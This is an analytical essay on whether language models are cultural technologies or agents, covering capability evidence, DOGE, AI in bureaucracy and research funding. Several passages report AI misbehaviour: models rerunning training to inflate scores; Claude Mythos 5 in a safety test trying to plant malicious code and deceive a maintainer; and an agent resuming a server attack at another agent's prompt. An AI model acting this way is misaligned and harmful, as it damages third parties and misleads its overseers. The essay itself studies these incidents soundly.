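He calls his own perspective Gopnikism, a word Shalizi thinks he coined. It treats culture as a store of useful information about the world, which people, especially young ones, discover by experiment. Language models pass this information on, and sometimes distort it, but their only contact with the world is through text. Farrell and Shalizi put more emphasis on the formulas and stereotypes that make up much of culture. Scientific papers, Shalizi notes, follow a rigid pattern so that readers can quickly find which chemicals or algorithm the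 researchers used. People with limited powers of reasoning rely heavily on such patterns, so a machine that can combine nearly all of them could be very useful without being intelligent. In Shalizi's view, models supply what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect, the common stock that intelligent people leave behind, as distinct from intelligence, which dies with its owner.

Interactionism, which Farrell associates with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, is about how people respond to what models produce. Human brains are so quick to detect agents that people see faces in clouds and gods behind thunder. Language models trigger the same reaction, though Farrell thinks there is no agent behind their output. Interactionists disagree about the consequences. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier expect AI misinformation to persuade fewer people than many fear, partly because humans are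 good at spotting flaws in other people's arguments. Two other scholars reply that a model's errors are its best guesses at a likely answer, so they may sound more plausible than the truth and go unnoticed. They call the resulting gap between what sounds true and what is true "modal drift".

The structuralists, represented by Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, regard language as a system whose parts get their meaning from their relations to each other, rather than from the world or from speakers' intentions. In their view, a language model captures that system well enough to produce real culture, though nobody intends what it produces. Weatherby worries about bureaucracies in which models turn all data into summaries and all language into data. Ted Underwood, who starts from similar premises, hopes that models will let scholars map ways of thinking and find new ones, much as writing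 let people compare and revise texts.

The role-play perspective comes from a Nature article by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who illustrate it with the game of Twenty Questions. A human player picks an object and then answers questions about it. A language model need not have picked anything. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and it settles on one only when it has to name it. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. A model can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, a rejected lover or the rogue AI of science fiction, depending on what came before, and none of these is its true self.

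Farrell notes that this last perspective focuses more than the others on how a cultural technology might also act. Shanahan thinks it is not yet very useful to say that language models have beliefs or desires, but he expects the line between playing a role and being an agent to blur as these systems do more in the world.

### Long tasks and new discoveries

By late 2026 there was much more evidence about how well models act. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR then put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later,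 at about 12. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities continue to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

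Individual figures are uncertain. Cotra explains that the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests included few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would take to do them. But the trend is far too large to be noise. To finish a day's programming, a model has to run code, find what fails and change its approach. This means acting on a changing environment, which no library catalogue does. However, METR still chooses the task, and the environment is a computer.

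Models have also discovered results that nobody had written down for them to retrieve. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that arrangements based on a grid are essentially the best possible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

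The proof refutes the idea that language models can only transmit what people already know. Farrell and colleagues could reply that it recombines existing mathematics, and their paper does suggest that large models may help people discover unprecedented connections. But human mathematicians also recombine earlier work, so this reply does not distinguish the model from an intelligent agent. A better defence is that mathematics needs no contact with the physical world, so the proof does not show that language models can learn about an unfamiliar environment by experiment, which is the ability Gopnik cares about most.

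*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to that ability, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method that would match a recent human invention they had not seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the tested models had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from the first idea to the final analysis. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. However, it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for this and excluded improvements that fell outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The method from Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance.

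Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also fell short of its result, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. This is good evidence for the Science paper's view of innovation, but it concerns a single invention, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

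Some of the behaviour they describe is less convenient for Farrell and colleagues because, although it is poor science, it is recognisably the pursuit of a goal. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

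In other tests, too, models did worst where success was hard to define. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, according to the same summary. Hong (2026) of Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its work.

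Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, which suggests that AI systems struggle to improve through experience. This is the result most directly relevant to the paper's definition of an agent. People who play badly at first revise their picture of the game, and Farrell and colleagues say that agents make this kind of revision while large models do not.

### Harmful conduct in a safety test

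In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

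Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people if the researchers asked it directly. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

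The institute had set the overall goal of solving the challenge, but the model chose the intermediate goal of deceiving a stranger. That falls short of a person deciding what to live for, but it is hard to reconcile with Shalizi's claim that these systems lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps working towards a set temperature when conditions change. An agent that looks for another route when one is blocked easily meets that standard. Shalizi was describing a language model that produces text on request, whereas the institute tested models that could use tools and see the results.

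Another possible explanation is that the model was playing a hacker in a game and wrote what such a character would do. This could also explain the contradictory answers, since a direct question may lead the model to play a more scrupulous character. But an explanation that fits both the attack and the model's disapproval of it does little to predict what the model will do next. Knowing that the attacker was in character also wouldn't help the victim.

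### Whether models are still samplers of text

Shalizi gives the mathematical version of the paper's description. Developers train a model on text to minimize a penalty, which is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match those of the text. A prompt narrows the range of likely continuations, and the answer is a random draw from that range. Shalizi concludes that telling a model to be an agent merely makes it produce text that would follow a description of an agent.

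Reinforcement learning has a different target. In a common version, developers reward successful outputs and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an output *y* would be

*p*new(*y*) ∝ *p*old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of success by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the success rate rises from 1% to more than 99%.

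The model is still a sampler, and in this formula an output that was impossible before stays impossible. This supports Farrell and colleagues, because reinforcement learning starts from what human text made likely. But a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, including proofs that nobody has found, so its output after training depends heavily on which sequences the reward selects. Shalizi allows for this in a footnote, where he says that developers can "tilt" the distribution away from the training text, for example with human feedback, and that the possibilities are huge. When the reward comes from a program that checks a proof or runs code, it tilts the model towards correct answers, and it is then misleading to say that the model simply samples text with no regard to truth.

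The Science paper's description still fits better on tasks where no program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The weak results on judgement and open-ended research fit that warning. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgement. If it could do so quickly, this part of the Science paper's description may soon be out of date.

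### A cultural technology that acts

A system can be both a cultural technology and an agent. A professional ghostwriter, for example, is an agent who has absorbed the conventions of thousands of cover letters and passes them on to clients. An AI system that looks for vacancies, writes the letters and sends them would still depend on the earlier applicants in the paper's example, but it would also decide whom to write to. This is consistent with the paper's statement that people should not view large models "primarily" as agents, but not with its statement that the two are "fundamentally different".

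The difference matters for the institutions hoped for in the paper. Libel law could restrain print because a person decided what to publish and a court could hold that person responsible. In the institute's test, people chose the challenge and switched off some of the safeguards, but nobody decided to target the maintainer of that software project. For that case, the way employers supervise staff who can act in their name is a better model than editors and libel courts. Employers limit what staff may do, keep records of what they did, and make somebody responsible for it.

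## AGI expectations, government and social science, 2025 to 2026

Some people close to the second Trump administration expected AI to replace government staff. In January 2025 the administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a programme under Elon Musk to cut the federal bureaucracy. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* (2025), Farrell called wild claims about AGI "plausibly among the justifying reasons" for it.

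AGI-preppers are people who want governments to prepare for AGI to arrive within a few years. Farrell quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, that by 2027 AI will probably be "smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering". He argues that anyone who believes this has little reason to keep the National Science Foundation or most other institutions that organise human experts.

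Farrell thinks that projects like DOGE "follow naturally" from such beliefs, but a government that expects AI to be able to replace its staff in two years still needs the staff until then. Amodei and Pottinger, for example, made their prediction in an article that called for tighter controls on chip exports, which officials have to enforce.

### The evidence about DOGE

Farrell's most direct evidence is a conversation he had after DOGE was announced but before it properly got going. He told somebody close to the project that tearing out the government's capacity to make decisions would weaken the United States abroad. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, that this didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026. It is now late 2026, and the leading models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. Farrell does not name the person, who had no formal role in DOGE,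 so readers cannot tell whether this view influenced any decision.

The other evidence is public, and Farrell and Shalizi collected it in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. In 2025 Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argued for "DOGEmaxing", which would enable "software to eat the state" and bring in private forms of governance. In March 2025 Dean Ball, who soon afterwards joined the White House and became the main drafter of its AI Action Plan, imagined managers saying "jump" to up to millions of AI agents, which would ask in unison how high. He connected this with the theory of the unitary executive, under which the president has full control of the executive branch.

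These statements show that policy thinkers with access to the administration linked AI to presidential control of the bureaucracy, but not that this idea caused the cuts. DOGE was already two months old when Ball's essay appeared, and he noted the connection "with interest" rather than proposing it as a plan. DOGE staff did use language models for tasks such as rewriting regulations, but this doesn't require a belief in AGI.

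There are also many rival explanations for DOGE. Feeney (2025), in UnHerd that March, lists four aims that puzzled observers ascribed to it: balancing the budget, reducing regulation, making government efficient and attacking Trump's enemies. Don Moynihan, in *DOGE*, points to the blogger Curtis Yarvin's appeal to Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance. Yarvin portrays democracy as broken beyond repair, and he was calling for the dismissal of all government employees a decade before ChatGPT. USAID, one of the first agencies that DOGE helped to dismantle, paid for food and medicine abroad, which a language model could hardly replace.

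Farrell accepts much of this. He and Shalizi write that "there are many overlapping causes". In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post on Programmable Mutter, he says he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading neo-reactionary manifestos online. But his wording has become firmer. He wrote "plausibly" in 2025, then "helped inspire" in the paper and "helped fuel" in the post's title, without much new evidence in between. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. Expecting AGI gave some people a reason not to worry about cuts that others wanted for other reasons.

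The same post distinguishes DOGE from reformers who also want a more effective government. DOGE's supporters think officials should respond mainly to the people at the top, so they value AI as a way around inertia and resistance. The reformers want to trust officials more and give them the freedom and tools to respond to the public. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) likewise attributes the trouble to the aims of the people behind the AI rather than to what it can do.

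### Coarse-graining and the Chicago grain trade

*AI as Social Technology* extends the Science paper's argument from culture to institutions, especially bureaucracy. Its main idea is coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex thing and drops the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission to keep track of who would probably beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Prices, official categories and the other lossy summaries that Farrell took from Hayek and Scott serve the same purpose among millions of strangers. Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a coarse-graining of the text it was trained on, and ask what happens when it interacts with the older kinds.

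Their best example of how a coarse-graining shifts power comes from William Cronon's history of Chicago, *Nature's Metropolis*. In the nineteenth century, the city's grain trade sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Honest traders on all sides gained, but the owners of the elevators, which were large grain silos, gained more than the farmers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that grade 1 wheat may contain up to 2% dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while grade 2 may contain up to 6% and sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers 500 bushels with no dirt and receives $500. Another delivers 500 bushels with 4% dirt and receives $450. The elevator owner mixes the two loads into 1,000 bushels with 2% dirt, which just qualify as grade 1, and sells them for $1,000. The owner makes the $50 profit entirely because the grades don't show how far each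 load was from the limit. The first farmer was paid nothing extra for wheat that was cleaner than grade 1 required, and the second was paid the grade 2 price for wheat that was then sold as grade 1.

Farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have the same difficulty with AI, or perhaps more. A farmer could find out the limits of each grade, but nobody can fully state which details a language model drops when it summarises a case. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear, and that people will fight over them more.

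### Common cases and rare ones

Some of what a model loses is predictable. Training reduces a model's average error, so a kind of case that makes up 1% of the examples has only about 1% of the influence. Farrell and Shalizi apply this to the public comments that US agencies must invite before they issue a regulation. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 9,900 repeat familiar arguments and 100 report problems it had not known about. A system designed to flag unusual comments would also raise more false alarms about ordinary ones.

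| | Familiar comments sorted correctly | New problems recognised | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9,702 of 9,900 | 0 of 100 | 97.0% |
| System B | 9,504 of 9,900 | 80 of 100 | 95.8% |

Anyone who judges by average accuracy will choose A, which misses everything the agency did not already know. B does better if the agency values one new problem at least as much as three familiar comments. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote, argues that public participation is promising largely because it can provide such new information, which AI is poorly suited to finding. In 2019, Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein made a related point about individual decisions. An official who meets an odd case uses it to understand the policy better, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence.

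Farrell and Shalizi say that every statistical model will face this dilemma, including kinds of AI that nobody has invented yet. That is right for a model of fixed ability, but a better model can beat both A and B in both columns, and developers can give rare cases more weight. An agency can also ask a language model to check each comment against the draft regulation and list every point the draft does not address, without fixing categories in advance. They cite no test of how well recent models do this. A small staff with 10,000 comments to read will also miss things, and Farrell and Shalizi concede that bureaucracies are "notoriously terrible at incorporating feedback".

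### The case for an AGI bureaucracy

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AGI to handle unusual cases better than today's systems. (Hammond also wrote about DOGEmaxing.) Their example is the US tax authority, which fully automates the start of audits for people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because those returns are simple enough for fixed rules. These people are therefore audited at a high rate, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take account of claimants' circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

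Bullock and colleagues argue more broadly that AGI would not have the limits Simon saw in human officials. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, and they see two ways to use it. A government could run one vast system that copies itself to handle many tasks at once and shares information between the copies. Or it could keep the offices and hierarchy that Max Weber described and fill the posts with AI agents. The agents would work faster than people, stay dispassionate, treat similar cases alike and keep up with increasingly complicated law.

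They openly acknowledge the risks. An AGI's decisions might be impossible to inspect. An agency cannot punish an AI as it would a person, and a model that many agencies share could repeat one harmful decision in all of them. Cheap monitoring could lead to enforcement so complete that it becomes oppressive. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. The AI might also pursue goals of its own. They warn that even if it obeyed perfectly, a handful of people could end up controlling the whole bureaucracy, which they consider "incompatible with the institutional features that support free societies". In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns against moving too fast with too few safeguards as well as against moving too slowly, a position far from DOGE's.

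### Trade-offs that nobody can optimise

Farrell and Shalizi reply that this misunderstands what bureaucracies do. Agencies carry out orders, but they also choose between aims that have no common measure, so faster and more obedient workers would not clearly be an improvement. Simon and two co-authors gave the example of the Work Projects Administration, a Depression jobs programme meant both to help the unemployed immediately and to stimulate the wider economy.

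Suppose, again with invented figures, that one project employs 1,000 people and leads to $3 million of further private spending, while another employs 600 people and leads to $5 million. The second project gives up 400 jobs for an extra $2 million, so it is better only for someone who values $1 million of spending more than 200 jobs. A computer can calculate the 200, but it can't determine whether that is too many jobs to give up. As Recht puts it, "you can't optimize a trade-off". Officials at every level face such choices and settle many of them by adjusting to their peers, superiors and subordinates. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that central command might be only a small part of how organisations coordinate.

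Farrell and Shalizi add the technical objection that language models increasingly turn into "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that scaling will not readily fix this. They cite Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's errors into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, rose as models reasoned for longer.

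A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, rises. If an older model has 8 units of bias and 2 of variance, its incoherence is 20%. A newer model with 1 unit of each is 50% incoherent but has only a fifth of the total error. An agency can also reduce variance by running the same case several times before it acts. The finding still counts against the predictability that Bullock and colleagues promise, because a claimant should not win or lose by the luck of one run. But it bears more directly on the rationalist fear of an AI that consistently pursues a single wrong goal, and it makes that failure seem somewhat less likely.

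### What more capable models would change

Better models would weaken several of Farrell and Shalizi's objections, because they would make fewer mistakes, recognise more unusual cases and examine more options. Farrell and Shalizi themselves expect large gains from combining information an organisation already holds, such as paper files in Nebraska, statistics gathered in Florida and national data held near Washington. They also expect language models to translate between the jargons of the US armed services, which now cause serious failures of coordination. But some of these differences in jargon reflect real differences in how the services operate, and a smooth translation could hide them until an operation goes wrong.

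More capable AI helps much less where people corrupt or suppress the data. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If leaders turn to AI-written reports instead, officials can have their subordinates write documents that will mislead the AI. Repression also makes unrest harder to predict, because it prevents the open dissent from which a model could learn. A more capable model might detect more of the lies, but it would still have to infer what people were too afraid to reveal.

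Capability also would not settle how many jobs a million dollars is worth. But an AI might still be able to do an official's job, because officials cannot optimise such choices either. They settle for something acceptable, and a sufficiently capable AI could presumably do the same and bargain with other agencies too. The argument from trade-offs therefore shows that the choice is political, but not that only a human can make it. It leaves open who authorised the choice and who can reverse it, and on those questions Bullock and colleagues are closer to Farrell and Shalizi than the dispute suggests.

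### Who pays for social science

On September 6, 2026, the New York Times published an essay by Gopnik, Evans and Farrell on the funding of research into such questions. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) summarises the essay. The social sciences grew out of the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, when people wanted reliable information about what machines were doing to society. The journalist Henry Mayhew calculated that hundreds of Londoners lived by gathering bones, rags and cigar ends from the streets. Now the Trump administration has slashed federal money for social science, while OpenAI and Anthropic promise large sums for research on the move to an AI economy. The three fear that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it".

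Farrell himself suspects that the companies fund this work partly because Americans dislike the building of AI infrastructure and the companies want to make it more acceptable. His worry about incentives is reasonable, but he gives no example of a finding that company money has distorted. Independent funding would still be worthwhile, because researchers who depend on a company have reason to avoid questions it dislikes.

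The press also talked a lot about catastrophe that month, after security incidents involving AI agents and the resignation of an Anthropic employee over existential risk. Farrell dismissed much of the commentary as "bong-hit P(d00m)ing", a joke about P(doom), a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. He is right that people can learn little from such an estimate about how the technology works. But the security incidents were things that AI systems had done, and Farrell asks people to study that kind of evidence.

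### Storybooks, alignment and ordinary security

He and Shalizi did discuss the incidents in The Economist on October 28. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) compare language models to the illiterate Yugoslav singers whom the scholar Albert Lord described in 1960. The singers learned stock characters, phrases and situations, and used them to build a new version of an epic at each performance instead of memorising thousands of lines. A language model does something similar with nearly everything that people have written and digitised. An agent connects the model to ordinary programs that carry out its instructions and report the results, which become part of the story the model continues.

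Shalizi and Farrell use this to explain both how agents prove theorems and how they misbehave. During an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one OpenAI agent seemed to realise what it was taking part in and stop. It resumed after another agent sent it "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which Shalizi and Farrell think moved it into a different story. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, published the next day, Farrell argues that AI is not an individual intelligence in the making, but that it does more than parrot what people have said.

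This account gives action a much larger role than the Science paper did. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior whether or not that behavior suits the character. An agent may attack a server because a story led it to do so or because training rewarded similar shortcuts, and the two causes need different remedies.

The account is also somewhat at odds with Farrell's interview for the Polycrisis podcast, published on November 3. According to the hosts' summary in Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, he said that researchers at AI companies are so preoccupied with creating new intelligent beings that they fixate on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, and neglect basic cybersecurity. Better security could have contained the Hugging Face agents. But if agents can slip from one role into another, alignment research is also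 needed to find out when they do so and how to prevent it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position close to Farrell's, with one large difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The three now argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, that institutions need serious reform, and that alignment is only one of many defences society needs. They want resilience, the most neglected defence, to become central.

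Unlike Farrell, Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. They doubt that this is close because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests. But they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, to get early warning if they are wrong. Farrell and Shalizi call the fights over AI timelines "irresolvable" and want to move the debate away from them. Kapoor and colleagues have the better approach, since the speed of AI research determines how long governments have to build the institutions that all five want.
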